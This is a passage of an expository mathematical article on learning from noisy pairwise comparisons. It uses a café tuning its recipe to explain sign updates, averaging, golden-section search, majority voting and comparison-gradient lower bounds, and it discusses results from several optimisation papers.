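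Noise also makes the average step shorter near the target, which is what the learner needs. Take a customer with a large tilt and add a small gradient g. The direction of g + ξ is almost the direction of ξ, turned slightly towards g. The angle is roughly the sideways part of g divided by ‖ξ‖, while the part of g along ξ has no effect on the direction. Averaging over tilts that are equally likely in every direction gives

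E[(g + ξ)/‖g + ξ‖] ≈ (1 − 1/d) · α · g, where α = E[1/‖ξ‖].

Near the best recipe, the average step is proportional to the gradient, although no single answer contains anything about the gradient's size. That information comes from how evenly the customers split. A steep slope leads nearly all of them to choose the better recipe, while a gentle one changes the answers only of those who were close to undecided. The factor α gives these customers the most weight, since 1/‖ξ‖ is large when the tilt is small. Chen and colleagues find the same proportionality when the randomness is in the answer and follows a smooth link function.

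With a single ingredient there is no sideways part, and the approximation has to be replaced. Let p be the probability density of the tilts. For a small slope g,

E[sign(g + ξ)] = 2 ∫₀^g p(u) du ≈ 2p(0) · g.

Now everything depends on p(0), the density of customers who are nearly undecided at the best recipe.

Ana and Ben's case has no such customers. Their tilts are perfectly symmetric, but they disagree everywhere between 30 and 50 grams, so the average step there is zero and the recipe drifts. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because their answers are the same at 35 and 45 grams even though the average slope has the opposite sign. At 35 grams Ana's slope is −30 and Ben's is 10, for an average of −10. At 45 grams their slopes are −10 and 30, for an average of +10. Chen and colleagues use slopes in the same proportions to prove that, when raters' objectives differ, even exact comparisons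 may not reveal the direction of the average gradient.

In a more realistic café, customers' favourite sugar levels follow a normal distribution with mean 40 grams and standard deviation 10 grams. Average dissatisfaction is still (x − 40)² + 100, but the tilts now follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 20, and p(0) is about 0.02.

*Nonlinear gradient mappings and stochastic optimization* (Jakovetić, Bajović and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for a closely related rule that takes the sign of each entry of a noisy gradient. The noise must be independent and have a symmetric density with a single peak at zero, which excludes Ana and Ben, but it can be unbounded and even have infinite variance. In a simulation with 16 quantities and infinite-variance noise, the sign rule's average error over 100 runs went towards zero, while ordinary gradient steps with the same noise didn't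 settle. A very large tilt does no special harm to a sign update, because it still moves the recipe by only one step.

These proofs depend on the noise being symmetric. *Sharp High-Probability Rates for Nonlinear SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise via Symmetrization* (2025) traces the assumption back to Boris Polyak and Yakov Tsypkin, whose 1980 theorem Lobanov and colleagues also use. When the noise is partly asymmetric, *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (2024) guarantees only that the learner gets near a point with zero gradient.

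### How many answers does one ingredient take?

Near the target, each step now has a systematic part proportional to the remaining error and a random part of length η. To average out the random part, the learner has to shorten its steps over time. Suppose step k has length η/k, and let h be the curvature of f at the best recipe, which is 2 for the café. For a large enough η, the results of Jakovetić and colleagues imply that

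√k · (x_k − x*) → N(0, V), with V = η²/(4ηp(0)h − 1).

When the number of answers k is large, the error approximately follows a normal distribution with variance V/k. This property is called asymptotic normality, and it means that halving the typical error takes four times as many answers.

The best choice is η = 1/(2p(0)h), which gives

V = 1/(4p(0)²h²).

For the café with normally distributed favourites, the best η is 12.5 grams and V is 157. After 157 answers, the recipe is typically within about a gram of the best one, and after 628 it is typically within about half a gram.

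These figures assume the tilts are independent. If one mood gave twenty answers in a row the same tilt, twenty answers near the target would give about as much information as one. Reaching one-gram precision would then take about 3,100 answers.

They also assume a good choice of η, which depends on p(0) and h, and the café knows neither. If η is too small, progress is extremely slow. With η = 1, the total distance covered after k steps is at most 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, which grows only logarithmically. Going from 10 grams to 40 would take about six trillion answers, even if every one pointed the right way.

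Polyak–Ruppert averaging is the usual remedy. The learner takes steps that shrink more slowly, of length η/k^θ with θ between one half and one, and reports the average of all the recipes it has tried:

x̄_k = (x_0 + ... + x_{k−1})/k.

Longer steps bring the recipe to the target sooner but leave it fluctuating there, and averaging cancels most of the fluctuation. With η = 1 and θ = 0.7, the same 30 grams could take as few as 2,000 steps. The average still includes the early, bad recipes, but their influence shrinks like 1/k, faster than the random error, which shrinks like 1/√k. In the long run the variance is 1/(4p(0)²h²), the same as with the best η, and achieving it doesn't require knowing p(0) or h.

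*Optimal non-asymptotic bound of the Ruppert-Polyak averaging without strong convexity* (2017) describes this averaging procedure as asymptotically optimal because its variance reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical minimum for estimators. That result applies to learners who receive noisy gradients, and averaging doesn't recover the information customers leave out when they name only the winner.

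### Several ingredients, and an error in the averaged formula

With several ingredients the curvature becomes a matrix H = ∇²f(x*), the table of second derivatives of f at the best recipe. The variance becomes a covariance matrix, which gives the variance for each ingredient and how errors in different ingredients go together. For steps of length η/k, Lobanov and colleagues obtain

V = (η²/d) · (2ηbH − I)⁻¹, with b = (1 − 1/d) · (c/√d) · α.

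Here I is the identity matrix, and b is the factor that turns the gradient into the average step. The formula requires 2ηb times the smallest curvature to exceed 1. Smirnov and colleagues find the best η, which again depends on quantities that comparisons don't reveal, and then analyse the averaged recipe. Under their independence and symmetry assumptions, the theorem gives

V = d/((d − 1)²α²) · H⁻².

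This result is too small. The standard formula for averaging, which they use in their appendix, is

V = (bH)⁻¹ · S · (bH)⁻¹,

where S is the covariance of a single step at the best recipe, for η = 1. That step is either e or −e. Its average is zero, and each of its d entries has an average square of 1/d, so S = I/d. Lobanov and colleagues have the same I/d in their formula. But the appendix of Smirnov and colleagues uses S = (c²/d²) · I. They get this by first averaging the step over all directions e and only then computing the covariance, which leaves out the randomness of drawing e. Their own definition of the step's error includes that randomness.

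With S = I/d the result is

V = d²/(c²(d − 1)²α²) · H⁻²,

which is larger than the printed one by a factor of d/c². That is 2.5 for two ingredients and about 156 for 100.

A calculation with normally distributed tilts confirms the correction. If each entry of ξ has standard deviation σ, working out α gives

V = (π/2) · d · σ² · H⁻².

For d = 1 this agrees with the one-ingredient result. Each further ingredient adds the same amount, which makes sense because the café still gets one answer per round but has more to find out. The printed formula instead gives 1.27σ²H⁻² for two ingredients, less than the 1.57σ²/h² for one, which would make it easier to tune sugar and cocoa together than sugar alone. If cocoa has the same curvature and the same spread of tilts as sugar, reaching a typical error of one gram in each takes about 314 answers, while the printed formula gives 127.

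Smirnov and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, that the averaged recipe is at least as precise as the last recipe with the best η. If f curves equally in all directions, the two now have exactly the same precision. In a direction where f curves ten times as steeply as in its flattest direction, the last recipe has about five times the variance of the averaged one.

Their simulation could not have revealed the factor of 2.5 error, because the paper doesn't compare the measured spread with the predicted number. They ran the algorithm 10,000 times on a quadratic objective with two variables, from different starting points, and recorded the last recipe for η = 5, the last recipe for the best η, and the averaged recipe. The histograms show that the best η concentrates the results much more than η = 5 does, and that averaging changes the spread again.

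The bound Δ on the tilts appears in neither covariance formula. It limits the variance indirectly, because tilts shorter than Δ make α larger than 1/Δ. But a population with a few extreme customers and many nearly undecided ones can have a large Δ and still be easy to learn from.

The growth with d is harder to avoid. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives one way to avoid it when the learner only needs to find a point where the gradient is small. If f varies in only k directions, the number of comparisons the paper's method needs grows with k instead of d. The analysis assumes bounded error, so it doesn't directly apply to raters with different tastes.

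### What does it cost to see only the winner?

Imagine that customers could report their slope as a number, such as "I'd gain 6 points per extra gram of sugar". Averaging such reports would give a variance of σ²/h², where σ is the standard deviation of the tilts. The sign update has 1/(4p(0)²h²). To reach the same precision, it therefore needs

1/(4p(0)²σ²)

times as many judgements. The curvature cancels, and only the shape of the noise matters.

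| Distribution of the tilts | p(0) when σ = 1 | Judgements needed, relative to averaging slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.29 | 3 |
| Normal | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Laplace | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Heavy-tailed, p(u) = 3/(2(1 + \|u\|)⁴) | 1.5 | 0.11 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than the normal distribution. The heavy-tailed distribution belongs to a family that Jakovetić and colleagues use as an example.

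Throwing information away can halve the number of judgements needed because plain averaging handles long tails badly. A customer with a huge tilt shifts the average a lot, but under the sign update that customer gets one vote, like everyone else. Jakovetić and colleagues show that when the noise density p is known, the best possible rule is to step by −(log p)′ of the noisy gradient. For normal noise this is proportional to the gradient itself, so averaging is best. For Laplace noise it is exactly the sign, so the café would lose nothing by asking only for the winner.

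The sign update compares worst under uniform noise, the only bounded noise in the table. It fails altogether for Ana and Ben, whose tilts are also bounded, because p(0) is zero there. A bound limits how extreme customers can be, but a sign update's precision depends on how many of them are close to undecided.

The comparison also favors averaging because it assumes that people report their slopes without error. If the tilts are normally distributed, averaging loses its advantage once reporting a number adds an independent error whose variance is more than 57% of the variance of the tilts. An error that large is quite plausible, given how poorly people estimated city distances in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

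## What does a bound on the noise guarantee?

A bound on the gap error or on the tilt guarantees that a learner gets near the best recipe, but errors within the bound can stop it from getting any nearer, however many questions it asks. With a bound on the error rate, the learner can get arbitrarily close, but it needs more answers, and repeating a question must not keep producing the same mistake.

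### Bounded gap noise: searching one ingredient at a time

Learning by small steps works poorly under bounded gap noise, because two similar cups soon differ by less than Δ. Lobanov and colleagues let the learner compare recipes that are far apart. Their method picks one ingredient at random, searches for the best amount of it while the others stay fixed, and then picks another.

Each search uses golden-section comparisons. Suppose the café knows the best amount of sugar lies between 0 and 100 grams. It compares 38.2 grams with 61.8, two points that divide the range in the golden ratio of about 1.618. If the cup with 38.2 grams wins, the best amount can't lie above 61.8, because f has a single valley, so the café discards that part of the range. The golden-ratio points of the remaining range are 23.6 and 38.2, so the next comparison needs only one new recipe. Each comparison shortens the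 range to 61.8% of its length, and after ten it is 0.8 grams long.

If two cups differ by less than Δ, the answer may be wrong, and the café may discard the part of the range that contains the best amount. Chervonenkis and colleagues prove that one such mistake does little harm. Suppose the café compares s with a larger amount t and wrongly discards everything below s. Then f(t) exceeds f(s) by at most Δ. Because f is convex, moving left from s can't lower it faster than moving from t to s did. The discarded stretch is 1.618 times as long as the distance from s to t, so the best amount in it beats s by at most 1.618Δ.

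Over n comparisons, the losses add up to at most 1.618nΔ. More comparisons shorten the final range but also allow more losses, so there is a best time to stop. For the café with Δ = 1, that is after about 16 comparisons, when the theorem guarantees a recipe within 29 points of the best, which means within 5.3 grams.

Lobanov and colleagues write the total loss as a constant times Δ, whereas the bound from Chervonenkis and colleagues has an extra factor that grows like log(1/Δ). This factor is necessary for convex functions in general. For example, suppose f rises like −Δ · log(1 − x) on the range from 0 to 1, with the logarithm to base 1.618 and a straight line close to 1 to keep f finite. The golden-ratio points then always differ by Δ. If f is slightly flatter, they differ by less than Δ, so every answer can be wrong, and each wrong answer adds almost Δ to the café's loss. When f is both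 smooth and strongly convex, the loss does stay within a constant multiple of Δ, and the constant depends on L/μ.

### From dissatisfaction to grams

A small error in f can correspond to a large error in x. Take f(x) = x²/2, whose minimum is at 0, and Δ = 0.02. Between −0.2 and 0.2, f is at most 0.02, so a comparison between any point in this range and the optimum can come out either way. In general, a recipe with an excess dissatisfaction of Δ can lie as far as √(2Δ/μ) from the best one. Halving the width of this region requires reducing the noise to a quarter. For this reason, Lobanov and colleagues state their results in terms of f and warn that the recipe itself may not converge.

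Golden-section search can end outside the region. Suppose it has narrowed the range to between 0 and 0.41. It then compares 0.157 with 0.253, where the values of f differ by 0.0198, so the noise can reverse the answer. If it does, the search discards the optimum. All later gaps are smaller, so the noise can reverse those answers too. If every answer favours the larger number, the search ends at 0.41, where f is 0.084, about four times Δ. In the café with Δ = 1, the same errors would leave the search about two grams from the best recipe.

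A learner who knew that f was symmetric could do much better by comparing distant points. The values of f at −1 and 1.03 differ by 0.03, which is enough for a reliable answer. The learner could therefore find the point that is as good as −1 to within 0.02. The optimum is halfway between these two points, so the learner could find it to within 0.01. But a café has no reason to assume symmetry, which would mean that too much sugar is exactly as bad as too little.

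### The error floor with several ingredients

With several ingredients, progress becomes uncertain once the slopes are small. If f has slope g and curvature at most L along one ingredient, a perfect search over that ingredient lowers f by at least g²/(2L). Noise can make the result worse by a constant multiple of Δ, so improvement is certain only while g is larger than roughly √(LΔ).

The theorems of Lobanov and colleagues turn this threshold into guarantees for three types of objective. In the table, Λ is the sum of the curvature limits of all the ingredients, F₀ is the excess dissatisfaction at the start, and R is the largest distance from the best recipe to any recipe at least as good as the first one. The table omits constants.

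| Objective | What the accuracy ε measures | Searches needed | Tolerated noise Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-convex | Length of the gradient | ΛF₀/ε² | ε²/Λ |
| Convex | f(x) − f(x*) | ΛR²/ε | ε²/(ΛR²) |
| Strongly convex | f(x) − f(x*) | (Λ/μ) · log(1/ε) | με/Λ |

The method needs as many searches as coordinate descent, which is the same method with exact slopes, and each search adds only a logarithmic number of comparisons. The error therefore falls at the usual rate until it reaches a floor. Under strong convexity, the floor for f is proportional to Δ, so making the error ten times smaller requires ten times less noise. In the non-convex case, the floor for the squared gradient is proportional to Δ, so making the gradient ten times smaller requires a hundred times less noise. A tenfold gain in accuracy also requires a hundred times less noise when the objective is convex but may have flat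 stretches, where a small slope can persist over a long distance.

Lobanov and colleagues also show the floor in a simulation with 100 variables and Δ set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0001. The error fell steadily and then levelled off, with a lower floor when Δ was smaller. The theorem for their accelerated method, the paper's main result, assumes Δ = 0, so that method has no such guarantee.

For some methods, the guaranteed floor is too high to be useful. Chervonenkis and colleagues adjust two ingredients by repeatedly cutting down a square of possible recipes. Even under strong convexity, their guaranteed error is roughly proportional to √Δ, because an error in the position found by one search affects where the next search is done. Suppose the best recipe has 40 grams each of sugar and cocoa, the café's curvature applies to both, and the square runs from 0 to 100 grams. With Δ = 1, the theorem allows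 an excess of about 11,000 points, which is more than the 7,200 points for the worst recipe in the square. They report that the method converged faster in practice than the theory predicted.

The sign update, which compares x + γe with x − γe, has a similar floor. If the cups are too close together, the noise hides the gap, and if they are too far apart, the curvature of f can mislead. The answer is certain to match the slope in direction e if that slope is larger than

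Δ/(2γ) + Lγ/2.

This threshold is lowest at γ = √(Δ/L), where it equals √(LΔ). With L = 2 and Δ = 1, each cup should differ from the current recipe by about 0.7 grams. Shrinking γ towards zero improves precision when answers are exact, but here it would make the answers useless.

### Bounded gradient noise: a neighbourhood of size Δ/μ

Under bounded gradient noise, the average sign update moves against the customer's own slope, ∇f(x) + ξ with ‖ξ‖ < Δ. It moves towards x* if this slope points at least partly away from x*, which it does far from the target. Strong convexity gives

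⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖²,

and the tilt can subtract at most Δ‖x − x*‖. Together,

⟨∇f(x) + ξ, x − x*⟩ ≥ ‖x − x*‖ · (μ‖x − x*‖ − Δ).

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x − x*‖ exceeds Δ/μ. Outside that distance, the average step points inward.

The inequality holds for each tilt, so the distribution of the tilts doesn't matter. They may be skewed to one side, and they may be correlated, as when one bad mood affects twenty answers in a row. If the steps shrink slowly enough, the recipe still reaches the neighbourhood and stays close to it.

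Every customer's favourite recipe lies within Δ/μ of the best average recipe. The customer's own slope is zero at their favourite, so the slope of f there is −ξ, and strong convexity then limits the distance to Δ/μ. Ana and Ben have tilts of size 20 and the café's μ is 2, so the limit is 10 grams. Their favourites, 50 and 30 grams, are both 10 grams from the best average recipe of 40 grams. The bound therefore guarantees that the café's final recipe is about as close to the best average recipe as the most extreme customer's favourite could be.

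Once the learner is inside the neighbourhood, the bound alone doesn't guarantee that it gets any closer to the minimum. For example, if f(x) = x²/2 again and every customer has the same tilt of 0.2, they all judge by x²/2 + 0.2x, which is lowest at −0.2. The learner converges to that point instead of the true minimum at 0. Asking more customers doesn't help, because they all share the bias. With μ = 1 and Δ just above 0.2, this permanent error of 0.2 is almost the largest the bound allows.

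The bound only limits the error. If the tilts were symmetric and some customers were nearly undecided, the error would disappear and the learner would reach 0, even if Δ were large.

Smirnov and colleagues assume that the noise is symmetric and bounded by Δ. They write that too large a Δ would prevent the method from reaching small errors, so they assume that Δ is small enough and leave its effect to other research. But a small Δ can't replace symmetry. Without symmetry, an accuracy of ε is guaranteed only if Δ is at most με, so no fixed positive Δ guarantees that the error goes to zero.

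The size of the neighbourhood also depends heavily on μ. If f(x) = x⁴/4, which is almost flat around its minimum, a shared tilt of 0.001 moves the learner's target by 0.1. If the objective isn't convex, the same argument shows only that the average step goes downhill wherever the slope is steeper than Δ. The learner may stop making progress wherever the slope is gentler, including on a plateau far from any good recipe.

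### Bounded error: paying with more answers

Bounded error slows the sign update but doesn't change its target. If each answer is right with probability exactly p, the average step points in the same direction as it would with perfect answers, but is 2p − 1 times as long. At p = 0.6, it is a fifth as long.

Many methods, including golden-section search, can't undo a wrong answer. The standard remedy is a majority vote. If the café asks the same question r times, it gets pr right answers on average, which is (p − ½)r more than half. The standard deviation of that number is √(rp(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the lead has to be about 1.64 standard deviations, which gives

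r ≈ 2.7 · p(1 − p)/(p − ½)².

This is the formula behind the earlier figures of about 65 answers for p = 0.6 and 270 for p = 0.55.

A method that asks 1,000 questions and gets each one right 95% of the time still ends up with about 50 wrong answers. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* includes a calculation of how many repeats make every majority right. The chance that a majority of r answers is wrong is at most exp(−2r(p − ½)²). Adding this up over N questions, all the majorities are right with probability at least 95% if

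r ≥ log(20N)/(2(p − ½)²).

| Chance p that an answer is right | Repeats for one question | Repeats per question for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 | 57 |
| 0.6 | about 65 | 497 |
| 0.55 | about 270 | 1,981 |

The last column comes from an upper bound, so fewer repeats may be enough. The number of questions has little effect on how many repeats each one needs. At p = 0.6, doubling the number of questions adds only about 35 repeats per question.

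But N can be very large. The calculation requires a limit on the number of questions that holds even after wrong answers, and the paper derives one for its accelerated method. If the café tunes sugar and cocoa, starts 40 grams from the best recipe and wants to come within 32 points of the lowest dissatisfaction, the limit is about nine million comparisons. At p = 0.6, each comparison needs 951 repeats, which brings the total to 8.5 billion answers. The constants in such proofs are very conservative, and the method would probably need far fewer answers in practice. Still, a rate that is nearly optimal for large problems is little guide to whether the method would be practical for a café.

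Bounded error multiplies the rates of Saha and colleagues by 1/(p − ½)². Without logarithmic factors and the starting distance, the rates become dL/(ε(p − ½)²) comparisons for smooth convex objectives and (dL/μ) · log(1/ε)/(p − ½)² under strong convexity. The accelerated method has the same factor, with 1/√ε in place of 1/ε. Saha and colleagues' method of repeating questions works even when p is unknown, and it needs only a logarithmic factor more comparisons, according to a formula given by Chen and colleagues.

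### Learning without repeating the question

Voting isn't always necessary. The method in *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* picks a random change to the recipe and asks once whether the changed version is better than the current one. The learner adopts the change if the answer is yes and otherwise keeps the current recipe.

Let D be the difference the change would make to f, and write a for the advantage p − ½. A customer who guesses accepts half of the good changes and half of the bad ones, so f changes by ½E[D] on average. A customer with advantage a accepts good changes more often and bad ones less often, which lowers the average to at most

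½E[D] − a · E|D|.

Random changes are as likely to point uphill as downhill, so only the curvature of f contributes to E[D]. That contribution shrinks with the square of the step length, while E|D| shrinks only in proportion to it. If the steps are short enough, the term in E|D| is larger and f falls on average.

With the best step length, the theorem gives an average gradient length over the run below ε after πkLF₀/(a²ε²) comparisons, where k is the number of directions in which f varies. Suppose the café starts with the right amount of cocoa but 30 grams too little or too much sugar, and is aiming for a slope of 2, which corresponds to being one gram off. The formula gives about 11,000 comparisons with perfect answers and 283,000 with p = 0.6, which is 25 times as many because a falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With p = 0.55, it would be 100 times as many.

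This result has two limitations. First, the step length in the theorem depends on k, so a learner who doesn't know k and uses the total number of ingredients instead loses the benefit of a small k. Second, the guarantee is for the average over all the recipes tried, so it doesn't identify which of them is good.

Asking each question once can also use answers more efficiently than taking a majority vote. Suppose the café uses the sign update for one ingredient near its target, with independent slips at p = 0.6. The average step is a fifth as long as with perfect answers, so the café needs 25 times as many answers for the same precision. If it asks each customer 65 times and follows the majority, the steps are almost as good as with perfect answers, but it needs about 80 times as many answers in total. Wrong steps are easy to correct here, so preventing nearly all of them isn't worth the extra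 answers.

### When do repeated votes stop helping?

*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* requires only that each answer is right with probability at least p, whatever the earlier answers were, so the votes don't have to be fully independent. The probability may also vary from question to question.

This condition fails when one mistake makes the next more likely. A customer who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent, and then 65 answers give no more information than one. Someone who always picks the first cup gives the same answer every time the café serves the cups in the same order. Swapping the order half the time would fix this but wouldn't help with a customer who mistakes bitterness for a lack of sugar.

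Such persistent errors may not show up in a customer's overall accuracy. Suppose one customer is always wrong about 10% of pairs and right two thirds of the time about the rest. Their overall accuracy is 60%, the same as that of a customer who is right 60% of the time about every pair. Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can raise the first customer's accuracy only to 90%, but it can bring the second's as close to 100% as the café wants, given enough repeats. The café can tell the two customers apart only by repeating individual questions.

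Asking different people avoids the problem of memory. Kornilov and colleagues propose a sign update in which each step follows the majority of several answers, each with independent noise. A larger panel makes the step more reliable if the noise comes from slips, but if people have different tastes, it only makes the step more likely to follow the majority's preference.

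## What changes when close options are judged less reliably?

Under bounded error, a customer who can tell 30 grams of sugar from 40 at least 60% of the time must also tell 39.9 grams from 40 at least 60% of the time. Kornilov and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic, and it matters more as the learner approaches the best recipe and the differences between the options shrink.

Suppose a customer with exactly average tastes answers according to Bradley–Terry. The café asks them to compare half a gram more sugar than the current recipe with half a gram less. The gap between the two options is two points for every gram between the current recipe and the best one. Ten grams away, the gap is 20 and the customer is practically always right. One gram away, the gap is 2 and the customer is right 88% of the time. A tenth of a gram away, the gap is 0.2 and the customer is right 55% of the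 time.

### The price of a close comparison

For a small gap t, the Bradley–Terry formula is approximately

F(t) ≈ ½ + t/4.

A gap of 0.1 therefore gives the better option 52.5% of the votes, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points over chance. The café needs about 1,100 votes to be 95% confident of naming the right option, by the majority-vote formula for bounded error. A gap of 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.25 percentage points and requires about 108,000 votes. In general, a gap of t requires about 11/t² votes, so a gap ten times smaller requires 100 times as many.

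The number of answers needed rises even faster when closeness is measured in grams. The function f is flat near the best recipe, so the gap in f between 40 grams and 40 + s grams is s². The 108,000 answers are needed to establish that 40 grams is better than 40.1. Halving the distance again would take 16 times as many.

Most of these votes would be wasted, since the café loses only 0.01 points by choosing 40.1 grams. A learner that must get within ε points of the best recipe can ignore gaps much smaller than ε. But it may still have to resolve gaps of about ε, each of which takes roughly 11/ε² answers.

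### How flat is the link at zero?

Jamieson and colleagues replace the fixed advantage of bounded error with one that can shrink with the gap t:

P(correct answer) ≥ ½ + min{δ₀, c|t|^β}.

The constant δ₀ caps the advantage that the condition requires on easy pairs, and β (κ − 1 in their notation) controls the advantage required on hard ones. With β = 0, the advantage never falls below a fixed level, which is the bounded-error case. Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry have β = 1, because both curves have a positive slope at zero gap. Values between 0 and 1 occur when the distribution of the rater's errors has a sharp spike at zero, so that the rater often judges even pairs with tiny gaps correctly.

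A larger β means a flatter link near zero gap. If a smooth link has zero slope at zero gap, its symmetry usually makes the next term cubic, so β = 3. A customer with this kind of link barely reacts to a difference until it reaches a certain size. A customer who guesses at random below some threshold doesn't satisfy the condition for any β, and no number of votes can resolve pairs below that threshold.

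For strongly convex objectives with d ingredients, Jamieson and colleagues prove that after T answers the worst-case excess dissatisfaction is at least of order

(d/T)^(1/(2β)) when β > 0.

Reaching an excess of ε therefore takes at least on the order of d · ε^(−2β) answers. Their method, which searches along one ingredient at a time, achieves the same power of T without knowing β, but its dependence on d is worse. They also prove that learners who see noisy scores f(x) + w instead of comparisons can't beat 1/√T, the rate for β = 1, so switching to noisy scores would not improve the worst-case rate.

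The sign update also works when the link is unknown. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, analyse it for links that rise at least as fast as a power β ≥ 1 near zero. The average step still points roughly downhill, but its length is proportional to the slope raised to the power β. If the slope is one tenth as steep, the average step is one tenth as long when β = 1 but one thousandth as long when β = 3, which is far smaller than the random movement.

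| Link near zero gap | β | Answers, strongly convex | Answers, convex and smooth | Effect of halving ε (strongly convex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed advantage | 0 | log(1/ε) | ε⁻¹ | A fixed number more |
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | ε⁻² | ε⁻³ | 4 times as many |
| Zero slope, cubic | 3 | ε⁻⁶ | ε⁻¹² | 64 times as many |

The table leaves out the dependence on d. For convex objectives, the general theorem gives ε^(−4β), which Saha and colleagues improve from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³ for linear and Bradley–Terry links. Setting the learner's step length and probe distance requires knowing β and how fast the link rises near zero, but not the rest of the curve. In the convex case, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the recipes tried has an expected excess below ε. Identifying which one would require further comparisons between close options.

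These are worst-case rates, and the café can do better. The lower-bound proof of Jamieson and colleagues uses quadratic objectives like the café's, but it restricts the learner to a range of recipes that shrinks as T grows. Without that restriction, the café can keep comparing two very different recipes. If it compares 10 grams more with 10 grams less, each gram of error produces a gap of 40 points, and a customer picks the better cup 98% of the time when the error is a tenth of a gram.

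This works because the café's objective is symmetric. Suppose instead that too much sugar is slightly worse than too little:

f(x) = (x − 40)² + 0.01(x − 40)³ + 100.

The sign update settles at the recipe where the two cups being compared are equally good. That recipe is half a gram below the optimum when the cups are 10 grams either side of it, and an eighth of a gram below when they are 5 grams either side.

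### The comparison gradient

Chen and colleagues work out how much a learner can find out about the slope from answers that are nearly coin flips. From here on, γ is the slope of the link F at zero gap, and h is the probe distance. Near a recipe x, the probability that x beats y changes smoothly as y moves away from x. They call the gradient of this probability the comparison gradient:

G(x) = ∇_y P(x beats y), evaluated at y = x.

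At y = x the probability is one half. A small change of length h in direction v then beats the current recipe with probability about

½ − h⟨G(x), v⟩.

By the chain rule, G(x) = γ∇f(x). At 39 grams, the café's slope is −2 and γ is ¼ under Bradley–Terry, so G is −0.5. A cup with 0.1 grams more sugar should therefore win about 55% of the time.

The factor γ can't be estimated from the answers, because they don't separate the slope of the link from the scale of f. Chen and colleagues prove that, however many questions an estimator of the gradient asks, its mean squared error is at least ¼‖∇f(x)‖² either for f or for 2f with a link stretched to match. In the café example, the answers alone can't show whether customers care little but taste keenly or care a lot but taste poorly.

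Even so, G can carry information about the slope's steepness that error-free answers lack. If a customer is always right, more sugar wins at both 30 grams and 39 grams. With a Bradley–Terry customer, G is −5 at 30 grams and −0.5 at 39, so the café can see that the slope has become ten times gentler. Chen and colleagues call a recipe ε-stationary with respect to comparisons if ‖G(x)‖ ≤ ε, which means that no small change wins much more than half the time. The café can check this from answers alone, so it can tell when progress has stopped.

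### Estimating it with random probes

The estimator compares the current recipe with a randomly changed one. For each comparison, the learner draws a random direction u, asks about x and x + hu, and records

(d/2h) · C(x, x + hu) · u,

where C is +1 if x wins and −1 if it loses. The average of these records estimates G(x).

When only sugar varies, u is +1 or −1 and each record is ±1/(2h). The table shows how a Bradley–Terry customer affects the estimate at 39 grams, where the true value is −0.5.

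| Probe h (grams) | 39 + h beats 39 | 39 − h beats 39 | Average estimate | Answers for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.03% | −0.125 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 22% | −0.456 | 317 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | −0.498 | 9,900 |

A probe of 2 grams gives a stable but badly wrong answer, because 41 grams is exactly as good as 39. Shrinking the probe from 0.5 to 0.1 grams reduces the bias to about a twenty-fifth of its size, but makes the estimate much noisier.

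In general, the variance of a single record is at most d²/(4h²). The bias is of order h if f is smooth, since the slope can change by up to Lh over the probe distance. If the curvature also changes gradually (a Lipschitz Hessian, in the language of the theorem), the main errors on opposite sides cancel and the bias is of order h². To reach a mean squared error of ε², the learner first makes h small enough that the bias is at most ε/2, and then takes

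T ≥ d²/(2h²ε²)

comparisons. In the smooth case, h has to be of order ε, so T is of order d²ε⁻⁴. With gradual curvature, h can be of order √ε, and T is of order d²ε⁻³. Making the error ten times smaller thus costs 10,000 times as many comparisons in one case and 1,000 times as many in the other.

A very steep slope causes the opposite problem. If customers get every question right, their answers can't distinguish a slope of 200 from one of 400. Chen and colleagues prove that without an upper limit on the slope, no fixed number of comparisons keeps the worst-case error finite.

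The learner then uses the estimator for optimisation, moving a small distance against the estimate at each step. If every step uses one comparison and u has length 1, all steps have the same length, so this is again a sign update. The expected number of answers needed to find a recipe that is ε-stationary with respect to comparisons is of order d²ε⁻⁶, or d²ε⁻⁵ with gradual curvature. These figures are higher because the learner has to keep moving while it averages out the noise.

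### Why a cleverer method can't do much better

Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds of the same order, d²ε⁻⁴ and d²ε⁻³, for every method of estimating G from comparisons. The proof uses objectives that hide their slope. Around the recipe x, let

f_θ(z) = ⟨θ, z − x⟩ / (1 + ‖z − x‖²/ρ²).

Close to x, this function has slope θ. Beyond a distance of about ρ, it bends back towards its value at x, so distant cups provide little information. Nearby cups have small gaps, so judging them is nearly a coin flip.

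The rest of the argument uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number. One comparison provides at most 22γ²ρ² units of it, split among the d entries of θ. After T comparisons, ignoring constants, the squared error is therefore at least roughly d/(ρ²T) for each entry of G and d²/(ρ²T) in total. Reducing the total to ε² requires T of order d²/(ρ²ε²).

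Smoothness limits how sharply f_θ can bend, and so how small ρ can be. The smallest ρ is of order ε for smooth objectives and √ε for those whose curvature also changes gradually. These values give the two bounds, which hold even for a method that knows the link function exactly.

Finding the direction of the gradient takes far fewer comparisons when the answers are error-free. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* gives a method that uses on the order of d · log(d/ε) comparisons and proves that no method can succeed with fewer than about d · log(1/ε). The method looks for directions perpendicular to the gradient, along which f barely changes, and takes the one remaining direction as the gradient's.

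With two ingredients, this search amounts to rotating the proposed change until the customer's answer flips. Each comparison halves the range of possible angles, so ten comparisons narrow it from 180 degrees to less than 0.2. But the search closes in on pairs of options that the customer values almost equally, and under the Bradley–Terry model the customer answers those comparisons almost at random.

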